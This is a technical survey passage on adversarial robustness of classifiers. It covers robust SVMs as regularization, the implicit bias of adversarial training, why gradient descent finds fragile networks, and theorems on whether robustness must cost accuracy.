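The two features are equally informative, because each has class means two standard deviations from zero. But a change of 0.15 is 0.3 standard deviations for the first feature and 3 for the second, which is enough to carry a typical value of the second feature across zero. Halving the second weight lowers standard accuracy by 0.13 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by 17 points. As in regression, the first steps away from the ordinary fit barely reduce standard accuracy. The last step in the table, from (4, 10) to (1, 0), lowers it by 1.5 points and raises robust accuracy by 3.5.

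No linear classifier has a higher robust accuracy here than (1, 0). When features are uncorrelated, the most robust weights are

$$w_i \propto \mathrm{sign}(\mu_i)\,\frac{\max(|\mu_i| - \varepsilon,\, 0)}{\sigma_i^2},$$

so the defender drops every feature whose mean is no larger than the budget and shrinks the others. At a budget of 0.05, the second feature would keep about half its weight relative to the first.

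### A robust support vector machine is a regularized one

In practice the defender has a finite training set rather than a known distribution. A support vector machine (SVM) fits a linear classifier by minimizing the hinge loss, $\max(1-m, 0)$ for an example with margin $m$, plus a penalty on the size of the weights. People usually add the penalty to prevent overfitting, but Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that it can also be interpreted exactly as protection against an attacker.

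Suppose the attacker can alter the $n$ training inputs by $\delta_1, \ldots, \delta_n$, and that the sizes of these changes may add up to at most $c$. If no linear classifier separates the two classes, then for every $w$ and $b$

$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\| \le c}\;\sum_i \max\big(1 - y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b),\,0\big) = \sum_i \max(1-m_i,\,0) + c\,\|w\|_*.$$

The right-hand side is the objective of a regularized SVM, with the dual norm as the penalty. A change of size $r$ lowers a margin by at most $r\|w\|_*$, so the attacker can add at most $c\|w\|_*$ to the total loss. Because the classes overlap, every classifier misclassifies some training example. The hinge loss of that example grows linearly as its margin falls, so an attacker who uses the whole budget $c$ on it adds exactly $c\|w\|_*$.

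Both conditions matter. If the classes are separable, the right-hand side is only an upper bound, because a small attack may leave every margin above 1 and cost nothing. The shared budget is also unlike the attacks in the rest of the literature, where the attacker can change every input by up to $\varepsilon$. Against that attacker the average hinge loss is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(1-m_i,\,0) + \varepsilon\|w\|_*,$$

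with equality only if no margin exceeds 1. The regularized SVM therefore minimizes an upper bound on the loss under the usual attack, and the bound is loose when many examples are far from the boundary. Xu and colleagues chose the shared budget deliberately. They regarded separate budgets as too pessimistic for noise, which seldom does its worst to every example at once. An attacker at prediction time can do exactly that.

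The theorem also shows that each penalty corresponds to an assumption about the attacker. A Euclidean penalty corresponds to an attacker who can change the input equally easily in every direction. Many people rescale their features to equal variance before training, which amounts to assuming that the attacker can move each feature in proportion to its standard deviation. This would be a serious mistake in the Gaussian example. The two features look identical after rescaling, so by symmetry a Euclidean penalty of any strength gives them equal weights. In the original units, those weights are proportional to (4, 40), and robust accuracy stays at 69%.

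Xu and colleagues extend the equivalence to kernel SVMs, which draw curved boundaries by fitting a linear classifier in a transformed space. In this version, the attacker moves points in the transformed space. If the kernel is continuous and the inputs are bounded, protection against these moves also gives some protection against small changes to the inputs. With the Gaussian kernel, however, the training data are always separable, so the penalty again gives only an upper bound.

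### When to spread the weight

If the attacker's total change across all features is limited, the SVM penalty is the largest absolute weight, and training becomes a linear program. This penalty pushes the large weights down toward the others, which is the opposite of what the first example required.

The two attacks can be compared on a problem with one strong feature of mean 2 and sixteen weak features of mean 0.5, all uncorrelated and with standard deviation 1. The formula for robust accuracy still applies, with $\|w\|_1$ replaced by the dual of the norm that bounds the attack.

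| Weights (strong feature; each weak feature) | Unaltered | Total change of at most 2 | Each feature changed by at most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2; 0.5), the ordinary fit | 99.8% | 92.1% | 85.6% |
| (0.5; 0.5) | 99.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% |
| (1; 0) | 97.7% | 50.0% | 93.3% |

Even weights are the best defence against an attacker who can change the features only by a limited total amount. Putting extra weight on the strong feature raises the average margin by twice the extra weight, but the attacker can cancel that gain by moving the strong feature by 2. Even weights are the worst of the three choices against an attacker who can change every feature slightly, because that attacker can make all sixteen weak features fail together.

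Even weights help for a similar reason when the attacker can change only $k$ features, each by a fixed amount. The margin falls in proportion to the sum of the $k$ largest weights. If a message's score of 6 comes from twelve words with a weight of 0.5 each, a spammer has to remove all twelve to bring it down to zero, but only two if it comes from two words with a weight of 3 each. Spam filters and Android malware detectors often face attackers of this kind, while image classifiers usually face attackers who can change every pixel.

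### What adversarial training converges to

The results so far describe the best classifier rather than the one training finds. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers trained with the exponential loss on data that some linear classifier separates perfectly. In this setting the loss has no minimum, so the weights grow without bound and only their direction converges.

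Under ordinary gradient descent, the direction of the weights converges to that of the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin, whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training point. No linear classifier is more robust to Euclidean attacks on the training data. Adversarial training with a Euclidean budget below this margin, $\gamma$, converges to the same direction, so in the limit it leaves the classifier unchanged.

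Adversarial training can get there much sooner, though. After $T$ steps, the error in the direction is of order $1/\log T$ for ordinary training and about $1/\sqrt{T}$ for adversarial training. The number of steps needed to get within $\eta$ of the limit therefore grows like $e^{1/\eta}$ for ordinary training and $1/\eta^2$ for adversarial training. At $\eta = 0.05$ these factors are about 500 million and 400, although adversarial training has a worse dependence on the number of examples. The faster rate also requires a budget that approaches $\gamma$ as the planned number of steps increases, and the defender doesn't know $\gamma$. With a fixed budget, the proof guarantees only a logarithmic rate, as in ordinary training, but with a better constant.

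The speed matters because real training stops after a finite number of steps, possibly well short of the limit. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in small networks trained to distinguish handwritten 2s from 9s. Adversarial training lowered the loss on unaltered training images faster than ordinary training did, but this advantage shrank as the networks became wider.

When the attack is bounded in a norm other than the Euclidean one, adversarial training also converges to a different classifier from ordinary training. Ordinary training still maximizes the Euclidean margin on the original points, while adversarial training maximizes it after the attacker has moved every training point to its worst allowed position. Suppose there are two training points, $(1, 0.1)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1, -0.1)$ with label $-1$. Ordinary training gives weights in the direction $(1, 0.1)$. Adversarial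 training with a per-feature budget of 0.05 gives the direction $(0.95, 0.05)$, and from a budget of 0.1 upward the second feature gets zero weight. As the budget approaches the largest margin achievable in the attack's norm, the classifier that adversarial training converges to approaches the one that attains this margin. For general norms, the guaranteed convergence rate is only logarithmic.

If the budget exceeds the largest margin, no classifier can classify every training point correctly under attack. Adversarial training then has a finite solution, which also minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on $\|w\|_*$. This matches the SVM theorem, except that the strength of the penalty depends on the data.

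### Why gradient descent misses robust networks

For linear classifiers on separable data, a mismatch between the attack and the Euclidean norm is what makes ordinary training end in the wrong place. Neural networks can go wrong even against Euclidean attacks. A two-layer ReLU network computes

$$N(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x + b_j).$$

Each term is a neuron, which is active when $w_j\cdot x + b_j$ is positive and otherwise contributes nothing. Suppose that gradient descent takes very small steps on the logistic or exponential loss and eventually classifies every training example correctly. By a known theorem, the direction of the parameters $\theta$ then converges to one that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions of the problem

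$$\min_\theta\; \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i.$$

This maximizes the margin relative to the size of the parameters, not the distance an input has to move to change the prediction. The two are equivalent for a linear classifier without a bias term. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) showed that they can conflict in a two-layer network.

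The simplest example has $d$ training points at right angles to each other, each of length $\sqrt d$, half labeled $+1$ and half labeled $-1$. Both of the following networks have one neuron per training point and output each point's label exactly.

- In the robust network, $w_j = 2x_j/d$ and $b_j = -1$. Each point activates only its own neuron and is far from activating any other. Flipping the output takes a change of length $\sqrt d/2$.
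- In the fragile network, $w_j = x_j/d$ and $b_j = 0$. Each point sits exactly on the threshold of every other neuron, so a small step can activate all the neurons of the opposite class at once. A change of length $2\sqrt2$ moves the output from $+1$ to $-1$.

With 10,000 dimensions, every input has length 100. The robust network withstands any change shorter than 50, but a change of length 2.83 can make the fragile one misclassify. Margin maximization nevertheless favours the fragile network because its parameters are smaller. Even if one rescales each neuron's input and output weights to minimize the parameter length without changing the output, the robust network's squared parameter length is about 100 times the fragile network's.

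The general theorem covers training points of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly at right angles to one another. For such data, a robust network exists, in which flipping any prediction takes a change of length proportional to $\sqrt d$. But every network satisfying the optimality conditions is fragile, however wide it is. If there are $m$ training points and a fixed share of them has each label, a change of length about $\sqrt{d/m}$ flips the predictions for all of them. This change lies along $\sum_i y_i x_i$ and is the same for every point, up to sign. It doesn't depend on the network, so it transfers to every network that gradient descent could reach from these data.

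The proof holds only when $m is at most a fraction of $d$, or roughly $\sqrt d$ if the points are random. In experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ random points, Vardi and colleagues found that a single short change still flipped every point at or close to the minimum margin. These points made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons hardly affected the change's length.

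*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem from attacks on training points to attacks on new inputs, and to much larger training sets. The inputs come from $k$ Gaussian clusters, and all inputs in a cluster have the same label. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to each other. Once the number of training examples exceeds $k$ by a logarithmic factor, every network that satisfies the optimality conditions classifies almost all new inputs correctly. But if each label has a fixed share of the clusters, changing the inputs by a length of about $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips almost all of these answers. A network with one neuron per cluster is just as accurate and withstands changes of length up to $\sqrt d/8$.

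The trained network behaves much like a linear classifier that adds up all the cluster centres, each with the sign of its label. With 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions and centres exactly at right angles to each other, a change of 10 to an input at a cluster's centre flips the linear classifier's output. Flipping the output of a robust network with one neuron per cluster takes a change of 50. The linear classifier is easier to flip because every cluster contributes a direction in which the attacker can push, whereas the robust network's output for an input is sensitive only to the neuron of that input's cluster. The difference disappears when there are few clusters.

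Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The training set therefore contains enough information for a robust classifier, so lack of data does not explain why gradient descent fails to find one, even with extra neurons. But both proofs describe two-layer networks trained on well-spread data, in the limit of very long training. They also construct the robust network by hand, without showing that any training method would find it.

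### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020, *Feature Purification*) proved that adversarial training can turn a normally trained network into a robust one. In their model, an input is noise plus a sparse combination of $d$ hidden features, which are directions $M_1, \ldots, M_d$ at right angles to each other. Only about $k$ features are present in any input, with $k$ well below $\sqrt d$. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the features present, with weights $w^\star_j$ of similar size.

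Ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network on such data gives nearly perfect standard accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. Up to constants and small factors, many of the neurons have weights of the form

$$w_i \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\ne j} w^\star_{j'} M_{j'}.$$

The first part is a single useful feature. The second, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, contains a little of every other feature. This mixture has almost no effect on natural inputs because they contain few features, but an attacker can exploit it by adding a little of every feature at once.

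As a rough example that ignores constants, let $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 25$, and let each present feature have size 0.2, so that an input has length 1. The network's score is then typically around 1 in size, and the mixtures in the 25 active neurons contribute only about 0.06 to it. Each neuron's mixture has length 0.25, so changing the input by 0.2 in the mixture's direction shifts every active neuron by 0.05. These shifts add up to 1.25, enough to flip a typical answer. Without the mixtures, the same change would shift the score by only about 0.05.

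Gradient descent produces the mixtures because each step adds whatever direction correlates with the label on average, and the weighted sum of all the features always correlates with it. Using more data, training longer, or penalizing the weights doesn't help. The harmful direction depends on the data, not on the random starting weights, so the same attack works on separately trained networks.

Adversarial training removes the mixtures. By the theorem, standard and robust accuracy both end up close to 100% for Euclidean attacks a little shorter than $1/\sqrt k$. The network withstands every attack of that size, even if the training attack is only a one-step gradient method. As $d$ grows, the total squared change in the hidden weights shrinks toward zero as a fraction of their total squared length. A linear classifier can classify such data perfectly when there is no noise, but changes of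 length about $1/\sqrt d$ defeat it because it has no thresholds to suppress many small signals.

### Is the robust network close to the ordinary one?

Within this model, the theorem proves that a robust network exists very near the ordinary one and that adversarial training reaches it with no real loss of accuracy. It is less clear how far this result extends beyond the model.

The thresholds are one reason to doubt that the move is always short. Allen-Zhu and Li do not train the biases but raise the activation thresholds on a fixed schedule during ordinary training. The ordinary network can therefore already ignore weak signals, and only its hidden weights need correcting. The fragile network in Vardi and colleagues' example with orthogonal points has no such thresholds. Its weight vectors already point in the right directions, but making it robust requires a large change: doubling their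 lengths and lowering every bias from 0 to $-1$. Whether the move is short therefore depends on what the ordinary network lacks.

The theorem applies to adversarial training that starts from the ordinary network and runs for a set number of steps. It does not show that a robust network trained from random weights would end up near the ordinary one. Allen-Zhu and Li started from the ordinary network partly because two separately trained networks can compute the same function with very different weights, which makes them hard to compare.

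Their experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs give weaker support than the theorem. In AlexNet and ResNet-34, two standard image networks, most neurons' weights after adversarial training had a correlation of roughly 0.8 or more with their weights before it, but only about 0.2 or less with their random starting weights. So adversarial training mostly adjusts features that ordinary training has already found, but the adjustments can be large. Two vectors with a correlation of 0.8 are 37 degrees apart and, if they are equally long, differ by 63% of their length. For ResNet-34, they also froze the earlier layers at robust weights, retrained the network from one chosen layer onward, and stopped adversarial training as soon as accuracy reached a target. Longer training could have changed individual neurons too much, since two neurons can even swap roles.

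The same experiments suggest that ordinary training easily brings back the weakness. Ordinary training of the later layers left the network with 0% robust accuracy, even when the earlier layers kept their robust weights.

The experiments differ most from the theorem in standard accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-34 classified 93.9% of unaltered photographs correctly and none under attack. Adversarial training from that network gave 83.9% standard and 61.9% robust accuracy with a per-pixel budget of 4/255 of the full range, and 73.7% and 46.0% with a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training from random weights gave about the same robust accuracy and slightly lower standard accuracy. If adversarial training only removed mixtures that natural images barely activate, standard accuracy shouldn't fall by 10 to 20 points.

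### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a possible reason for that tradeoff. They attribute much of a network's adversarial vulnerability to *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions for these features can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Few features are present in natural inputs, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that the interference adds up on a target.

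The attack works much as it does on dense mixtures, but the cause is different. In the model of Allen-Zhu and Li, every feature has its own dimension, and the mixtures are a by-product of gradient descent that the network does not need. Under superposition, representing extra features causes the interference, so reducing it may force the network to represent fewer features, which would lower standard accuracy.

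Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features sparser increased superposition, and the networks became easier to attack, apart from a dip where features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition at a given level of sparsity. In one comparison, features interfered with each other about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

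They trained the robust networks separately instead of starting from the ordinary ones, yet the pattern of interference between features was strikingly similar in both. This is some evidence that the two kinds of network are close even without a shared starting point, although it concerns the arrangement of features, not the weights.

For real networks, there is evidence only about how adversarial training affects superposition. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, a smaller image network, adversarially trained with different budgets. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's internal activations from a small number of features at a time. The more robust the network, the better the reconstruction, as one would expect if it had less superposition. But reconstruction error is an indirect measure, and simpler activations might be easier to rebuild for other reasons.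 Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in a real network, so their experiment can't show that reducing it would make the network robust.

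## Theorems on whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the standard accuracy of Allen-Zhu and Li's photograph classifier by 10 to 20 points, although their theorem predicts almost no loss. A better method might have avoided the loss, or the data might make some loss unavoidable. Since 2018, researchers have proved theorems that seem to support each possibility.

### A distribution where every accurate classifier is fragile

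In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed data on which robustness must reduce accuracy. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

With $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.03$ and $p = 0.95$, each weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. $x_1$ alone is right 95% of the time, so a classifier has to use the weak features to be more accurate than that.

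An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, can subtract $2\eta y$ from each weak feature. This changes each weak feature's mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. Their average then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. The attacker can't flip $x_1$, because that would take a change of at least 1.

The same attack limits every other classifier. Let $\alpha$ be a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs with $x_1 = y$, and $\beta$ its error rate on unaltered inputs with $x_1 = -y$, both averaged over the two labels. The classifier's standard error is $p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$.

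- If $x_1 = y$, the attacked input looks like an unaltered input with label $-y$ and a misleading first feature. The classifier answers $-y$ on such inputs with probability $1-\beta$, so it gives the right answer, $y$, with probability $\beta$.
- If $x_1 = -y$, the attacked input looks like an unaltered input with label $-y$ and a correct first feature. The classifier gives the right answer with probability $\alpha$.

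Since $p \ge 1/2$,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le p\beta + (1-p)\alpha \le \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)\beta + p\alpha\big] = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{standard error}.$$

A classifier with standard accuracy $1-\delta$ therefore has robust accuracy of at most $p\delta/(1-p)$. For $p = 0.95$, this bound is 19 times the standard error rate $\delta$.

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
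|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The classifier that uses only $x_1$ achieves the accuracies in the last row. Lowering standard accuracy from 99% to 95% raises the limit on robust accuracy by 76 points. The derivation makes no assumption about the form of the classifier or the amount of training data, so the limit holds however large the network or training set is.

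Ordinary training produces a classifier at the fragile end of this table. For slightly larger $\eta$ and $p \le 0.975$, Tsipras and colleagues proved that an SVM fitted with unlimited data has standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, so both accuracies equal $p$. They saw a similar pattern in a linear classifier for handwritten 5s and 7s, where the robust version used only the pixels most correlated with the label. Ordinary training on only a few of those pixels made the classifier even more robust than adversarial training did.

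### Separated classes

In the Tsipras construction, the classes overlap, meaning that the same input can occur with either label, because the Gaussian features can take any value and $x_1$ is sometimes wrong. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that image classes do not overlap in this way, and that robustness therefore need not reduce accuracy on them.

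Their theorem assumes that any two inputs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart, in the norm that limits the attacker. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an input by less than $r$, it is still within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the answer stays right. For two classes $X^+$ and $X^-$, the corresponding score is

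$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, X^-) - \mathrm{dist}(x, X^+)}{2r}.$$

The classifier's score has size at least 1 on every unaltered input and changes by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance. The classifier has 100% standard accuracy and 100% robust accuracy for any budget below $r$.

Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four image datasets. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and they defined distance as the largest change in any pixel. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from a subset of ImageNet's categories.

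| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Twice the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.200 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |

Apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images, every distance is more than twice the budget. SVHN comes closest to this limit, with a distance of 0.094 when twice the budget is 0.062.

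But the theorem is about every input that could occur, and Yang and colleagues measured only the images in the datasets. They acknowledge this, but argue that any images of different classes that are close together must be rare, because none appear in the test sets. This inference is weak in high dimensions. In a sample of 60,000 examples from the Tsipras distribution above, any two from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features. That is over thirty times the required distance of 0.12, so the sample would easily pass the separation test. Yet no classifier for that distribution can have both 99% standard accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy. The measurements are consistent with a model gaining robustness on real images without losing accuracy, but they don't establish that this is possible.

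The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the classifier. It uses distances to complete classes, but a learner has only a sample from each. A new image can be far from all the training images of other classes and even farther from those of its own class.

The networks that Yang and colleagues trained for robustness did much better on training data than on new data. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 43.5% of the test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, helped some of the methods. With TRADES on SVHN, it raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. At least part of the usual loss of accuracy therefore comes from the training method. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent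 in the data, but this evidence does not establish that.

### Too little data

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, finding it may take far more data than finding one that is only accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two Gaussian classes centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$ and every feature has the same noise level $\sigma$.

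Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of $\theta$ is $\pm1$ and $\sigma = 5$. The learner multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average as its weights. A single example gives standard accuracy above 99.9%, but robust accuracy is close to zero if the attacker can change each feature by 0.5. Ten examples raise robust accuracy above 99%.

The weights equal $\theta$ plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$ in each entry, where $n$ is the number of examples. On unaltered inputs, the noise mostly cancels out across the 10,000 features. But the attacker lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and the noise adds up in that sum. The true signal contributes about $d$ to the margin, and the noise lets the attacker subtract about $0.8\,\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$. For the signal to exceed that loss, $n$ must be at least of order $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$.

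One example still gives high standard accuracy if $\sigma$ grows like $d^{1/4}$ with a small enough constant. The number of examples needed for robustness then grows like $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can reduce this number by more than a logarithmic factor. With fewer examples, robust error is close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. With unlimited data, the classifier with weights $\theta$ is both accurate and robust.

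Robustness can require more training examples than standard accuracy, even when the classes are separated enough that some linear classifier makes no mistakes under attack. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves this for some distributions where the number of examples needed for standard accuracy doesn't depend on the number of features.

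The extra data may not need labels. We can check whether a small change to an input flips a model's answer without knowing the right answer, so unlabelled inputs can help make the model more robust. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves that in a simple statistical setting, learning robustly from unlabelled data takes only a constant factor more examples than learning from labelled data. On CIFAR-10, adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy by 21.7%, more than 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for a mixture of Gaussians, where robust learning is almost as easy as accurate learning if there is enough unlabelled data.

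Another method, robust self-training, uses the ordinary model to label extra inputs and then trains a robust model on them. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) uses a regression problem to illustrate why this can work. The ordinary model needs only a few labelled points to fit a straight line, but the robust model has to fit a staircase, which generalizes well only once training points cover the whole line. Labelling extra inputs with the ordinary model can supply those points, and this removes most of the accuracy loss.

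*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves a stronger result for linear regression. Robust self-training has no higher standard error than the ordinary fit, and its robust error is as low as its standard error. This can't hold in the regression model discussed earlier, where the true weights are easy to attack and a trade-off remains even with unlimited data. Self-training can remove a trade-off caused by having too few examples, but not one inherent in the underlying distribution. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training improved both standard and robust accuracy over adversarial training at every size of labelled training set.

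Some evidence also suggests that scarce data doesn't explain the whole loss of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues varied the number of handwritten digit images used for training and found that, as in linear regression, adversarial training improved standard accuracy when data was scarce and lowered it when data was plentiful. But real datasets are finite, so this doesn't show what would happen with unlimited data.

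### Too simple a model

A robust classifier may exist but be too complex for the model family being used. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example with $n$ features, each equal to $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. The attacker can change each feature by 0.5.

With 40,000 features, the sum has a mean of $800y$ and a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is almost always right. The attacker can shift the sum by 20,000. But rounding every feature to $+1$ or $-1$ before summing undoes the attack, so robust accuracy equals standard accuracy.

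No linear classifier can do the rounding. A classifier that looks at a single feature is right 51% of the time with or without an attack. Using more features raises standard accuracy but gives the attacker more to exploit. For linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, Nakkiran proved that

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le (\text{standard error})^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant that depends on the budget but not on the number of features. As in the Tsipras construction, near-perfect standard accuracy forces robust accuracy toward zero. Here, however, the restriction to linear classifiers causes the conflict, and a small change to the model removes it.

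Schmidt and colleagues found that rounding can also reduce the data needed for robustness. On data much like Nakkiran's, linear classifiers need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate, but a classifier that rounds its inputs first doesn't. Most pixels in images of handwritten digits are nearly black or white, which may be why networks became robust on digits long before they did on photographs.

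Rounding is not enough in Nakkiran's other example. The input is a string of random bits $z$ plus one extra feature equal to $\varepsilon g(z)$, where $g$ is a function with values 0 and 1 that is extremely hard to compute. The label is $g(z)$. A classifier can read the label off the extra feature, but an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can erase that feature. The classifier then has to compute $g$ from the bits, so any classifier that runs in less than exponential time has a robust accuracy barely above 50%.

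The separation theorem applies to this example because two inputs with different labels differ in at least one bit, which puts them at least 1 apart. A perfect robust classifier therefore exists for every budget below 0.5, but nobody could run it. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but points out that $g$ might instead be a function that is too hard only for neural networks of a given size.

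### Staying inside the original class

Even if the family contains a perfectly robust model, a learner that must choose a member of the family may be unable to find it. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) call such a learner *proper*, and call a learner *improper* if it may output a model outside the family.

Montasser and colleagues measure the size of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension is enough for a proper learner to succeed. They found a class with VC dimension 1 for which every proper learner fails under attack.

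A small version of their construction has 300 inputs, spaced so far apart that the attacker can't move one into the neighbourhood of another. Every model in the class correctly labels all 300 as positive. But each model also has 100 weak spots, each near a different input. A weak spot is an altered input that the model labels negative, and no two models share one.

Suppose that only 200 of the 300 inputs occur, and that one model has all its weak spots near the other 100, so it is perfectly robust. A training set of 100 examples contains at most 100 different inputs. A learner can avoid models with weak spots near those, but it has no information about which of the remaining inputs occur. Whichever model it picks, on average at least 50 of the 200 inputs that occur will have a weak spot nearby, so its expected robust error is at least 25%.

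The learner would succeed in this small version with enough examples, so Montasser and colleagues combined versions of every size into a single class, which still has VC dimension 1. However much data a proper learner has, it fails on some distribution, even though the class contains a perfectly robust model.

The small version is easy to solve if the learner may output a predictor outside the class. A majority vote of any three different models is right everywhere, because at most one of them is wrong at any weak spot. Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every kind of attack, though the data their method needs can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

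In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) reduced that to linear growth with a much simpler method. The learner draws many random samples from its training data, finds the member of the class with the lowest robust error on each, and takes a majority vote of the resulting models. If the class contains a perfectly robust model, the vote's robust error is of order $D/n$, where $D$ is the VC dimension and $n$ the number of examples. As in the small version, the vote works because on average only a small share of the models are wrong at the same altered input, even though each may be wrong somewhere near most inputs.

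The number of models in the vote has to grow with the dual VC dimension of the class. This equals the VC dimension for linear classifiers but is exponentially larger for some classes. Montasser proved that for these classes, a learner limited to fewer robust fits than the dual VC dimension may fail no matter how much data it has.

These results limit any search confined to the starting model's class. Fine-tuning is proper in this sense because it changes a network's parameters but keeps its architecture. Choosing from a list of near-optimal models is also proper. Neither method has a general guarantee of finding a robust model, even when the class contains one that is perfectly accurate. However, these are worst-case results and don't apply to every class. For example, with a finite list of $N$ models, a number of examples proportional to $\log N$ is enough to estimate every model's robust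 error, provided the defender can compute the worst attack on each example.

Voting doesn't guarantee that standard accuracy stays within the tolerance either. If no member of the class is perfectly robust, Montasser's method comes close to the best robust error in the class. Standard error is never higher than robust error, but if the best robust error is 40%, the guarantee still allows a standard error of about 40%, which could be a large loss of accuracy.

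### How far the best decision boundary moves

Suppose instead that the defender can use any classifier. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, asked how much the most robust classifier then differs from the most accurate one. The most accurate one, the Bayes classifier, picks the more likely label at every input. Let $A_0$ be the region where it predicts "positive", and $A_\varepsilon$ the corresponding region for a classifier that minimizes adversarial risk with budget $\varepsilon$.

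In any bounded part of the input space, Morris and colleagues proved that

$$d_H(A_\varepsilon, A_0) \le \begin{cases} C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ may have corners,}\\ C_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if the boundary is smooth.}\end{cases}$$

Here $d_H$ is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest any point of one region lies from the other. "Smooth" means that the direction of the boundary changes at a limited rate. The theorem holds for every attack norm, although the exact smoothness condition depends on the norm. It also requires that the probability densities be continuous and that the difference between the two classes' densities grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Neither rate can be improved in general.

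An earlier bound was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which is nearly useless in high dimensions. With 784 features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is 0.99, whereas $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.1. But the constants $C_0$ and $C_1$ still depend on the data and typically grow with the number of features. The corresponding result for finite data requires exponentially more examples as the number of features grows. With ten features and a budget of 0.1, even the mildest version requires on the order of $10^{15}$ examples.

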